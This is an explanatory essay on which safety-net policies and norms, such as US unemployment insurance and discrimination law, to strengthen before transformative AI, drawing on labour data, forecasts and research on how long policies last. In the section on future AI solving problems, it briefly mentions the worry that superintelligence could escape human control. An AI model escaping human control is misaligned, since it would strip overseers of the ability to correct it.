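# Which policies and norms to strengthen before transformative AI arrives

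## What does it mean to strengthen policies before transformative AI arrives?

Transformative artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If AI changed the economy faster than legislatures could respond, existing government programmes and laws, such as unemployment insurance and the law against discrimination in hiring and lending, would matter a great deal. Strengthening these policies in advance means changing them now, while the economy is still fairly normal, so that they are more likely to be in force and to work when transformative AI arrives.

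In the United States, unemployment insurance pays people who lose their jobs for a limited time, based on their past earnings. States set their own terms, but the usual limit is 26 weeks (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). A call-centre worker who lost a job at the start of June 2026 would therefore receive the last payment in early December. That limit suits an economy in which most people find another job within half a year. But if the employer has replaced the worker with software, and other call centres are doing the same, the worker may never find another job in that line of work, and the payments will still stop in December.

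Many people already stay out of work that long for ordinary reasons. In October 2026, 2.0 million Americans had been jobless for 27 weeks or more, 27.6% of all unemployed people, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Some of them never qualified for benefits, and nobody has shown that AI cost most of them their jobs. The worry is that transformative AI could make this group many times larger and keep it that large.

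### Policies, norms and the safety net

A policy is a law, programme or official rule that a government has adopted. A norm is a shared expectation about how people or organisations should behave, whether or not a law states it. Two examples are the expectations that adults should earn their living by paid work and that employers will not turn someone away because of race. Norms affect policy partly by shaping which hardships a government considers its responsibility. *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a report on AI and work from the Brookings think tank, revives political scientist John Kingdon's conclusion from four decades ago that an unfortunate condition becomes a public problem only when enough people believe it must change.

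The social safety net is the set of public programmes that support people whose income falls or stops. Economists designed much of their advice about it for recessions, after which employers hire again. In sustained unemployment, by contrast, high unemployment lasts for years because demand for human work has fallen. Algorithmic bias, the other main concern here, occurs when an automated or AI-assisted decision systematically disadvantages a group of people. For example, a program might rank women's job applications below those of equally qualified men.

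### Still in force, and still working

Anyone who wants to improve a policy for a distant and very different economy has to ask whether it will still be in force and whether it will still work.

Policy persistence is how much adopting a policy now raises the chance that it is in force at a later date. It is a difference between two probabilities:

persistence = P(in force later, if adopted now) − P(in force later, if not adopted now)

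Even a policy that is likely to last may not be worth adopting early, because it might be adopted later anyway. Suppose a new benefit adopted now has an 80% chance of still being law in 2035. If there is a 50% chance that Congress would otherwise create the same benefit by then, adopting it now raises the chance that it exists in 2035 by only 30 percentage points.

A policy continues to function if it is still in force and still achieves its purpose after conditions have changed. The call-centre worker's insurance has persisted but no longer functions, at least for that worker. British discrimination law may be another case. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts how British governments relied for years on existing regulators and laws to deal with biased AI systems. In a 2021 paper, the government conceded that the rules and norms guiding business were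 "in many cases not designed for modern technologies and business models". *From Turing to Tomorrow* argues for an updated legal framework on discrimination, and its argument does not depend on any risk that Parliament will repeal the old one.

Norms can outlive their usefulness too. If paid work became scarce, the expectation that income should come from a job could persist for decades and make it harder to support people without jobs.

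The opposite failure is a policy that works and then disappears. Congress lengthened unemployment benefits during the Great Recession and again during the Covid-19 pandemic. In its June policy framework for AI-related job loss, the AI company Anthropic (2026) interprets the research on both episodes as showing that the extra weeks helped families keep up essential spending and did little to discourage people from looking for work. But Congress made the extensions temporary, and they have lapsed, so they don't help someone who loses a job in 2026.

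A policy helps only if it passes both tests, so the most useful improvement depends on which test it is more likely to fail. Brookings describes Social Security, the federal pension programme, as a political bargain that has outlasted terms of office and partisan differences, so making it more durable would probably gain little. Unemployment insurance seems more likely to fail on function, which is mostly what a bill introduced by Senate Democrats in October 2026 tries to improve. According to Blake, benefits under the bill could last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reached 8.5%. Gig workers and others outside the ordinary system would get a separate allowance, and people displaced by technology could receive up to 26 further weeks of support while they retrain. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Senate. Even if it did, the call-centre worker might get the retraining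 support but not the 52 weeks of benefits, because national unemployment is less than half the rate that would trigger them.

### What AI can do, and what forecasters expect

In late 2026, AI systems do a large amount of skilled work, though unevenly. Amodei observes in the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could hardly produce working code four years earlier and now write most of the software at the leading AI firms. The February 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al.), produced with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, found that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. That figure is already out of date, since by December the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

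Forecasts of what comes next differ widely. Amodei, who has a commercial stake in the answer as Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that if current trends hold for another year or two, we will probably have AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" around 2027 or 2028. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly continue at its recent rate, accelerate dramatically because AI speeds up AI research, or slow and level off for lack of data or energy. If it levels off, transformative AI could be decades away.

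Very capable AI also may not change the economy immediately, because firms have to adopt it first. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* (September 2026) models every job as a bundle of tasks. For each task, the user can vary how well AI does it, how much of it AI does alone and how widely firms use it. The model then calculates growth, wages and employment in the United States in 2030. It also calculates the labour share, the part of national income paid to people for their work, which is about 60% today.

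| Case in the model | AI in 2030 | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | Economic effect similar to the internet's | +1.6% | 59.4% |
| Substantial | Able to do half of knowledge work, though people still do most of it without AI | +8.3% | 56.1% |
| Extreme | More productive than people at the vast majority of knowledge-work tasks | +32.4% | 45.2% |

Unemployment stays within its historical range in the modest and substantial cases. In the extreme case, it reaches 11.9%, and knowledge workers' pay falls by more than a tenth. Anthropic assigns no probabilities to these cases, and its model leaves out business cycles, government responses and very capable robots. Some economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme case was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest case understated what the data already show. When Anthropic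 surveyed 10,980 American adults in August, the typical answers implied an outcome close to the substantial case, with unemployment around 5% in 2030. About one in ten respondents held views that fit the extreme case.

### What has happened to jobs so far

Mass unemployment caused by AI has not occurred. The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, slightly lower than in October. The economy lost 6,000 jobs that month, while forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. The job loss is not statistically significant, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the threshold for a monthly change at about 122,000.

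The fall in the unemployment rate is less reassuring than it looks. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that about 178,000 people left the labour force during the month, and the official rate counts only people who have looked for work in the past four weeks or expect to return from a layoff. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the figures "awesomely strong" because he believed nearly everyone who wants a job has one, but other economists were alarmed. Retirement or lower immigration can shrink a labour force as easily as discouragement can, so the decline in the labour force is poor evidence that AI is displacing workers.

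The best evidence that AI affects employment concerns people at the start of their careers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith 2026), written for Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, presents the latest results from economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They use ADP payroll records to compare occupations whose tasks AI could largely do with occupations it barely touches. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the highly exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed ones. A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Most of the difference comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and it appears mainly where people use AI to automate tasks. Where AI mostly assists workers, employment is flat or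 rising.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim to prove that AI is the cause. The pattern remains when they exclude technology firms and when they account for interest rates and remote work, which rules out some obvious alternative explanations. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and the ADP sample shows larger gaps than national surveys do.

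*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), which had a different design, found no such damage. It used the government's household survey to examine graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when a new class looks for work and graduate unemployment is normally highest. Their unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but had not been searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

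These findings can both be true. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors count jobs in particular occupations, and a young person who cannot get into software development may take other work and never appear in the unemployment figures. Fairlie and Wu also compared 2026 with the four preceding years, so their baseline would already include some of any damage that had built up gradually since 2022. Other research is similarly divided. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's own economist, Peter McCrory, saw no significant US impact so far, after months of warnings from the company's chief executive. A modest effect on entry-level hiring seems more likely than not, but no effect on total employment is visible yet.

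Even the modest effect matters for the safety net because it falls on graduates looking for work. A graduate whom no firm hires generally cannot claim unemployment insurance, because they have not lost a job and have no earnings record. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows AI-related job loss through unemployment insurance claims, which is a sensible way to spot layoffs early but will tend to miss people who were never hired.

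### Three ways it could go

The strain a policy must withstand depends on whether demand for human work recovers. In a temporary shock, AI displaces many people at once and unemployment climbs as in a bad recession, but demand recovers and most of them find other work within one to three years. Longer unemployment benefits would support a displaced call-centre worker until they found another job.

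Suppose instead that unemployment rises to about 10% and stays there for most of a decade. Most adults still work, but those who lose their jobs compete for too few openings, and many of them eventually reach any fixed limit on benefits. The extreme case in Anthropic's model could turn into this kind of lasting high unemployment if displaced workers were slow to change occupations.

The remaining possibility is an economy that needs little human work. Output is higher than ever, but wages can no longer be the main source of income for most people. Unemployment insurance would then be hard to fund and hard to claim, since payroll taxes usually finance it and past earnings determine who qualifies. Anthropic's model doesn't go this far. Even its extreme case leaves workers with 45% of national income, partly because without capable robots there is still plenty of manual work.

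Anthropic's policy framework sorts its proposals by whether unemployment is about 5%, about 10%, or above any historical peak. The unemployment level is simple to measure, but the right response depends on how long the disruption will last, which the level doesn't show. Tax credits for firms that keep their staff might work well during a temporary shock. But the framework warns that in an economy that needs little human work, such measures could do harm by tying income more closely to employment when that tie needs to be loosened.

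During the first year, nobody may be able to tell which scenario has begun. Anthropic therefore recommends watching wages, labour-force participation, underemployment and the labour share alongside the unemployment rate. The unemployment rate alone could be badly misleading when work is scarce, because it leaves out people who have stopped searching. It can fall even while the number of jobs is falling, as happened in November 2026.

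## Why act in advance instead of waiting to see what happens?

If nobody can tell at first which kind of disruption has begun, a government that waits until it is sure will start late. A late start matters more when help takes a long time to reach people, as it has in the United States. In 1954 David McDonald, the president of the United Steelworkers union, proposed aid for people who lost their jobs to imports. Congress created such a programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, in 1962. Officials approved none of the first 26 applications, and the first workers qualified in November 1969, fifteen years after McDonald's proposal. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) attributes the delay to Congress tightening the wording during negotiations, the tariff commission reading it even more strictly, and the White House neglecting the programme.

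Lawmakers expected some workers to lose their jobs because of trade and passed a law in advance, as advocates of early action recommend. The delay shows why an early start matters, but also that a law passed in good time can fail to work from its first day.

### The case for starting early

Legislation and administration are slow even when most people agree. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, and that governments need years to recruit scarce experts and design legal powers that are flexible enough to use. They are writing about regulating AI developers, but a benefits office has the same problem because it needs trained staff, working software and clear rules before it can pay anyone.

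Some measures also gain value with time. A pension fund needs decades of contributions, employment statistics are much more useful if they go back to before the disruption, and new institutions need years to correct their mistakes. Early rules can also set precedents. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, reports that the last major international agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. The paper suggests that norms set now, for example on autonomous weapons, could likewise last into a period of very rapid AI progress.

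Governments that haven't prepared for a crisis have to improvise. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Robert Kennedy's view that if the American government had had only 24 hours to respond to the Soviet missiles in Cuba, it would have chosen a much riskier course. But crises also create majorities that did not exist before. In the recession law of 2009, Congress made its largest expansion of Trade Adjustment Assistance since the 1970s, extending it to service workers for the first time. A crisis may create the votes for a programme but leaves little time to design one, so it helps to have a tested design ready.

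Finally, some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will come out on top. Suppose the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and the winner could end up controlling nearly all the world's resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the two countries could agree now that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the gains. A country with a 20% chance of winning everything has the same expected share as one that is guaranteed 20%. But the guarantee is worth more to it, because the first fifth of such enormous wealth matters far more than the last. If, for example, the value of a share is its square root, then

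guaranteed 20%: √0.2 ≈ 0.45  
20% chance of everything: 0.2 × √1 = 0.20

The country most likely to win also gains from signing in advance, because a guaranteed 80% share is worth about 0.89 to it, while an 80% chance of getting everything is worth 0.80. Once one country has won, it no longer has any reason to sign.

Such promises are hard to enforce, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making them credible would be very hard. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) suggests that even unenforceable promises, such as an act of Congress full of commitments to other nations, would make good behaviour somewhat more likely. That may be true, but Congress could later repeal the act.

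The same reasoning may apply to income support within a country. Most workers today can't be sure whether AI will raise their pay or eliminate their job, so they have reason to favour insurance against the worse outcome. Once it is clear who has gained, those people will have less reason to agree to pay for it.

### Could future AI solve the problem for us?

Some people who expect superintelligence see little point in preparing for anything except the danger that it will escape human control. They reason that rules for sharing its benefits won't matter if it escapes, and that if it stays under control, it can presumably design better rules than we can.

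MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that waiting sometimes makes sense. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery dramatically, it makes little sense to invest much more in searching for drugs by hand. But they point out that some problems will arise before AI can solve them, and that solving a problem takes more than good advice. Negotiating treaties, holding elections and training officials still happen at human speed. To illustrate this, they ask the reader to imagine the past century's technological change happening while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

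They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, which many economists would doubt. Their point about timing doesn't depend on that forecast, because large job losses could come well before superintelligence. When those losses come, an AI system might draft an excellent unemployment law in an afternoon, but it couldn't assemble a majority in the Senate or give a state agency ten years of experience in paying claims. Detailed drafting can therefore wait more safely than the rest of the work.

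### Hilton's argument for improving institutions

Hilton (2019), in *AI & Policy 1/3*, asked which policies could make the arrival of transformative AI go better while its details were still highly uncertain. The answer draws on how governments, mainly Britain's, already plan for uncertain futures. Britain's Climate Change Act, for example, sets carbon targets but leaves open how to meet them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has regular review conferences, and the Office for National Statistics collects data that future governments will need.

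Hilton finds two methods in these examples. Policymakers can make permanent the things that should never change and leave everything else flexible, or they can give their successors good incentives, expert staff and reliable information. Hilton could not say what should never change for AI, which the first method requires, and so recommended the second, with measures such as regulators with expert staff and some independence from ministers, and outside checks on military uses of AI.

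Hilton places policies on a scale from general to specific. General policies improve a whole society, for example by making it more prosperous, more cooperative or better at making decisions. They would help with many future technologies, but they can backfire, as when better access to science helps a government build more dangerous weapons. Specific policies are small changes that one well-placed official could make and that would clearly affect transformative AI. A good specific policy would probably have more effect, and most campaign groups do concentrate on their own issue. But few such policies were identifiable in 2019, and convincing officials that AI could become very powerful might have started an arms race. Hilton therefore leans towards general policies without ruling out specific ones that are clearly beneficial. Hilton thought it was urgent to help governments that were already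 writing AI strategies do it well, but better to wait when an unanswered question determined whether a policy would help or harm.

Hilton also lists objections and leaves most of them unanswered. The evidence that good institutions make good decisions may be too weak, or AI may be so unusual that the evidence doesn't apply. Reformers could build the wrong institution, or one so powerful that a later government closes it. Better decisions may also be slower, and a more capable state could serve a would-be dictator. Governments might also adopt good practice anyway, making the effort redundant. Hilton has medium confidence in the conclusion and worries about having favoured institutional reform because it was the most familiar area.

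Some of the uncertainty has gone since 2019. Employers now use AI to screen job applicants, so lawmakers can write fairly specific rules about it. But no one knows which occupations will lose the most work, so Hilton's preference for general measures still looks right for income support. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* similarly opposes a special scheme for displaced programmers and favours unemployment insurance that can support any worker through any kind of shock.

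### The case for waiting

The argument for acting early assumes that policies tend to stay in force once adopted. If they do, bad policies will stay in force too. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a home-taping law that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. They propose that governments build up staff, information and legal powers now and hold off on strict rules until the need is clear.

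That is a good answer for the regulation of AI companies, but it works less well for income support, because people still have to pay rent while they wait for a government to create a benefit. Regular review is another way to limit mistakes, though it can make a programme easier to end. Trade Adjustment Assistance needed periodic renewal, and it lapsed in 2022 because Congress did not act. A review that leaves the programme running unless Congress votes to change it would avoid this. The risk of entrenching a mistake is also smaller for programmes with a long record. *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (Bruenig, 2026) argues that existing welfare programmes already solve the problem of supporting people without jobs, and that more productive technology makes them easier to afford.

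Waiting would also bring better evidence. Whether that evidence is worth waiting for depends on when it arrives. Suppose a state's benefits office needs a computer upgrade that costs $100 million and takes three years. There is a 20% chance of mass unemployment within a decade, and if it came before the upgrade, late payments would do $1 billion of harm. Upgrading now costs $100 million for certain. A state that waits for a clear warning spends nothing if the crisis never comes. If the crisis does come, the state pays $100 million when the warning is at least three years ahead and suffers the $1 billion of harm when it isn't. If *q* is the chance of a timely warning, the expected cost of waiting, in millions of dollars, is

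0.2 × [100*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*)] = 200 − 180*q*

Waiting is the better choice only if *q* is above about 56%. The numbers are invented, but three years is a lot of warning to expect from labour-market data that economists still can't agree on. Experts can miss a rapid trend for a long time even when the data are good. Winter and Bullock note that the International Energy Agency predicted for more than a decade that growth in solar power would level off, while the industry kept growing by about 25% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a clear threshold, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers, so that gradual change is harder to explain away.

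The shock may also never come. Winter and Bullock concede that most of the measures they propose would be redundant if AI progress stalled, but they think the stakes justify spending almost unlimited money and political effort anyway. That goes too far, because political effort is scarce and the same argument could justify almost any precaution against a large enough disaster. It is better to choose measures that are useful whether or not the shock comes. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for withholding help that workers need today. Faster benefit payments, for example, would help people laid off in an ordinary recession. A programme useful only in an economy that needs little human work is harder to justify this way.

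### Would new programmes discourage work?

Phil Gramm, a former chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, and Michael Solon of the Hudson Institute think that preparing in this way could do harm. In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* (2026), they argue that earlier programmes did little for displaced workers and raised costs for everyone else. In their view, new technology makes a country richer because workers and capital move quickly to better uses, and benefits slow that movement. They warn that expanding existing programmes could leave tens of millions of people idle.

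A 1988 study by the economists Lawrence Katz and Bruce Meyer found that each extra week of benefits kept a worker unemployed for up to one extra day. On that estimate, extending benefits from 26 to 52 weeks would lengthen unemployment by at most 26 days. This is a real drawback, but a modest one for up to half a year of additional income. It would probably matter even less if jobs were scarce, since another claimant would soon fill any vacancy that one passed up.

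Gramm and Solon also cite findings that people on Trade Adjustment Assistance returned to work more slowly than similar workers outside it and earned no more. Most of the older evaluations that Equitable Growth reviews were unfavourable. But a 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department found that participants had almost caught up after four years and were slightly ahead on some measures. A 2011 study found no overall effect on employment, although the programme's training raised the chance of having a job by 10 to 12 percentage points. People who choose training may be more determined to begin with, so that figure could be too high. The programme's larger failure was reaching so few people. The approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in the next two years, after the Reagan administration took a harder line on claims.

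Gramm and Solon's broadest evidence is weaker. They report that labour-force participation among able-bodied people in the poorest fifth of Americans fell from 68% in 1967 to 36% while welfare spending rose. The two trends don't show that welfare caused the fall. People are in the poorest fifth partly because they aren't working, and the makeup of that group has changed a lot in six decades.

Gramm and Solon support some preparation. They want a national system that uses AI to assess unemployed people, train them and match them to vacancies, combined with a mandatory work requirement. In a temporary shock, that might work better than only paying benefits for longer. But if a shortage of jobs kept unemployment high for a decade, the work requirement would mostly penalise people for being unable to find work.

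### If institutions change slowly

The case for waiting depends heavily on how quickly AI changes the economy. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly AI improves. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs quickly while clinical trials still take years.

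Kapoor and his co-authors criticise two common attitudes to institutional bottlenecks. Many AI executives, and some of their fiercest critics, assume that superintelligence would remove them. Others treat existing professions and rules as fixed and try to protect them from AI. Kapoor and his co-authors would rather reform the institutions, for instance by making drug trials faster without making them less safe. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they don't see preserving the status quo as a goal in itself.

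Kapoor and colleagues expect gradual change, but they don't recommend waiting. They want serious institutional reform and call resilience, roughly a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI's risks. These positions are consistent because government is one of the institutions that change slowly. If a company can replace its call-centre staff in a year and Congress needs five years to reform unemployment insurance, slow adoption elsewhere in the economy won't help those workers much. Slow change does make a timely warning more likely, which strengthens the case for delaying expensive measures that would be hard to reverse.

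The main disagreement is about whether AI will start to improve itself. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI research will become a self-reinforcing loop, producing systems so capable that past rates of adoption will be a poor guide to future ones. Kapoor and his co-authors take the possibility seriously but see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they first tested AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

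### Measures that both sides could accept

People with very different forecasts already agree on some policies. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan joined forecasters who expect radical change within a decade. Both groups support independent audits, governments that can track what AI is doing, and more openness from AI developers.

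The easiest income-support measures to agree on are administrative: quicker payments, better data on who is losing work, and the kind of job matching Gramm and Solon propose. These are useful in an ordinary recession and easy to reverse. Rules that expand support only when unemployment is high, as in Anthropic's framework, might also attract some sceptics, because they cost little if the shock never comes. Gramm and Solon would probably still object to longer benefits, since they think the payments keep people out of work.

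Permanent new benefits are much harder to agree on. If the AI Futures Project is right about the pace of change, a government that waits for clear evidence may run out of time to build them. If change takes decades, a large programme adopted in 2027 would probably need redesigning before most of the job losses arrived, and by then its beneficiaries might resist any changes.

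## How long do policies and norms last, and what makes them last?

A programme adopted in 2027 can help displaced workers in 2035 only if it still exists then. Researchers have tested two opposite beliefs about its chances against long records of laws, spending programmes and agencies, and found both wrong: that a government programme never ends, and that the next majority will undo whatever this one does.

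### A century of close votes

A law may last 50 years because most people like it, in which case somebody would probably have passed it eventually. Its age alone is therefore weak evidence of persistence, which depends on what would have happened if it had not passed. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff found a way around this problem in a Stanford job-market paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*.

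Freitas-Groff traced the history of more than 800 state policies that American voters have decided by referendum since 1900, all with votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, which is usually 50%. If a measure wins 50.3% of the vote in one state and a similar one wins 49.7% in another, public support is practically the same in both, but only the first state gets the law. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. They plot a later outcome, here whether the policy is in force, against the share of the vote, and measure the jump at the threshold. Nothing else about the states should change abruptly at the threshold, so the jump is the effect of passing the measure.

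Passing a referendum raised a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 and 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Many of the policies that failed were passed in the first few years or decades after their defeat, but the gap barely narrowed after that.

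Policies last much longer than campaigners tend to assume. Some charities that estimate the value of a policy campaign assume that a win brings the policy forward by about five years. Freitas-Groff thinks a narrow win keeps the policy in force for closer to a hundred extra years. A campaign may have an even larger effect if nobody else would have proposed the policy, because without the campaign the policy would lack the supporters who can try again after a narrow defeat.

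Supporters of a defeated measure often try again. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, applied the same method to local votes on preserving land. Places where a measure narrowly failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums than places where one narrowly passed, and to pass about 0.28 more. These later victories made up for only part of the initial loss.

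Freitas-Groff attributes this persistence to people no longer paying attention. A referendum takes place when interest in its subject is unusually high. Interest then falls back to normal, and few people campaign to repeal the policies that passed or revive the ones that failed. Policies that directly affected more people, or that newspapers had covered heavily beforehand, persisted somewhat less, which fits this account. Freitas-Groff found no sign that voters changed their minds or that policies built up their own support. Persistence also didn't vary with a policy's importance or its projected effect on the state budget, so the laws that lasted weren't just trivial ones that nobody bothered to remove.

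The design covers only policies on which voters were almost evenly split. A more popular policy would more often pass later anyway, even if it failed at first, and Freitas-Groff's simulations suggest that persistence is about a quarter weaker for policies with more than 55% support. There are also too few votes on any one subject to estimate persistence separately for, say, unemployment benefits. Smaller samples of state laws, acts of Congress and foreign referendums show a similar pattern, but over shorter periods.

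The 40-point estimate is probably too high for most income support benefits, mainly because politicians can bargain over their size. Persistence looks weaker for taxes, which a legislature can set at any level, unlike a ban. Bills that fail in Congress also often pass later in a milder form. An early victory may therefore have little effect on whether some version of the policy eventually exists, though it could still affect how generous that version is.

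Freitas-Groff also pointed out that a policy can stop mattering while still in force, and that people who expect transformative AI to upend everything may need to worry about that instead of repeal. The referendum study doesn't measure this problem of continued function.

### Federal programmes and agencies

Federal spending programmes look more fragile. The political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003. According to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, a programme in its first ten years had a 4 to 5% chance each year of either dying or changing into something else, and a 1% chance of outright termination. At those rates, about 90% of programmes reach their tenth birthday in some form, but only 60 to 66% reach it without a major change:

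still alive: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90  
alive and not restructured: between 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 and 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66

After about a decade the risk begins to fall. Some 15% of programmes die within 20 years.

Elections have a considerable effect on how long programmes last. A programme is more likely to be ended when the party make-up of Congress differs from what it was when the programme was created. Terminations jumped in the first year of the Reagan administration, when Republicans had just taken the Senate, and again after they won Congress in the 1990s. Heavy losses of seats by the old majority also tend to reduce spending on programmes.

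Agencies are closed more often than programmes. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, examined 398 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and 227 of them (57%) had ended by the close of that period. The risk of closure started low, peaked at around five years in some of their estimates and around twelve in others, and then fell. Carpenter and Lewis had expected this pattern. They reasoned that politicians wait at first, because they learn about an agency mainly from rare failures and scandals, and closing one is expensive and practically irreversible. The risk then rises as bad news accumulates, and later falls because the agencies that remain have mostly proved themselves. This differs from the older view that an agency is weakest at birth and grows safer every year as it acquires allies.

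The same reasoning implies that a government short of money will close fewer agencies, because closure costs money before it saves any. Staff need severance pay, other agencies have to take over the work, and the agency's supporters in Congress want something in return. Carpenter and Lewis did find fewer closures when deficits were large. They also found that an agency's risk of closure was over 60% higher when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency.

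They expected closures to be rarer when unemployment was high, but each additional percentage point of unemployment was associated with about a fifth higher risk of closure. They guess that this is because unions had less bargaining power in such years. No year in their data had average unemployment above 9.7%. In a period of mass unemployment, deficits would presumably be large too, and deficits and unemployment would have opposite effects on the risk of closure.

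### Why the findings are compatible

Four-fifths of narrowly approved state policies survive a century, while more than half of federal agencies don't survive 50 years. Part of the reason for the difference is that an agency's work can continue after the agency is abolished. In 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board and divided its duties among other regulators. Carpenter and Lewis count that as a termination, but a study of whether the government still regulated savings banks would have found no change.

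The need for regular funding probably explains some of the rest. A state law that forbids something can remain law for decades without another vote, whereas many federal programmes need a new appropriation every year, which gives their opponents a regular opportunity to cut them.

The studies also measure different things. Berry and his co-authors estimate how likely a programme is to survive, while Freitas-Groff estimates how much more likely a policy is to exist because it passed. Suppose a federal programme has an 85% chance of lasting 20 years, and there is a 45% chance that Congress would have created it by then if it had failed the first time. By Freitas-Groff's measure, its persistence would be 40 percentage points, the same as in the referendum study, even with a 15% chance of termination.

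The three studies largely agree on timing. Most changes to a policy come within its first decade or two, and policies that survive that long are fairly safe. Party politics also does the most damage in the first decade, possibly because politicians are still thinking about the fight over the policy's adoption.

### What makes a policy last

The studies disagree about the cause. Freitas-Groff thinks old policies are safe because nobody is thinking about them. Berry and Howell attribute their safety partly to interest groups and officials who have had time to organise in their defence. The second explanation is an example of policy feedback, the effect of a policy, once adopted, on political support for keeping it. Béland, Campbell and Weaver (2022) review the large literature on policy feedback.

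Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, is a standard example of a policy that its beneficiaries protect. Congress passed it in 1965 despite long opposition from the medical profession, and it was running within a year. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), recount that President Johnson expected older people to mobilise to protect their new benefits, and they did. The quick start helped, because voters defend a benefit they already receive more readily than one promised in four years' time. The size of the benefit also matters. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s was supposed to concentrate money on about a dozen distressed cities, but by the time Congress passed it, 227 congressional districts were eligible for the same total funding. Each place got too little to be worth defending, and within a few years the programme was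 absorbed into another funding stream.

A programme can have defenders besides its recipients. Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes, also pays hospitals and insurers and brings federal money to state governments. In a 2021 interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik credited Medicaid with helping to save the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law that expanded it. He thinks a means-tested programme has a reasonable chance of lasting if it reaches the working poor as well as the very poorest, and if the public sees its recipients as deserving. He rejects the old saying that programmes for the poor are always politically weak.

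Private investment also helps protect a policy. A hospital that builds a new wing because it expects Medicaid to pay for the patients will lose money if Congress cuts Medicaid, and it has lobbyists to oppose the cuts. Patashnik regards this kind of hard-to-reverse commitment as one of the main things that distinguish lasting reforms from those that unravel. Income benefits attract less of this investment than health programmes because recipients spend the money on many different things, so no industry depends on unemployment insurance the way hospitals depend on Medicaid.

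The way Congress funds a programme also affects how long it lasts. Stuart Kasdin, interviewed alongside Patashnik, compared programmes that need an annual appropriation with entitlements, which pay everyone who meets the rules in permanent law, and with tax breaks. The annually funded programmes had the shortest lives. Programmes with a dedicated source of income, like Medicare, tended to last longer. Kasdin was surprised to find that income support and health programmes ended more often than others, although their recipients have an especially strong need to plan ahead. Income support therefore probably needs more protection than an average programme, and an entitlement with its own funding would provide some. However, Kasdin warns that money reserved for one purpose isn't available when needs change, and needs could change a great deal in the 2030s.

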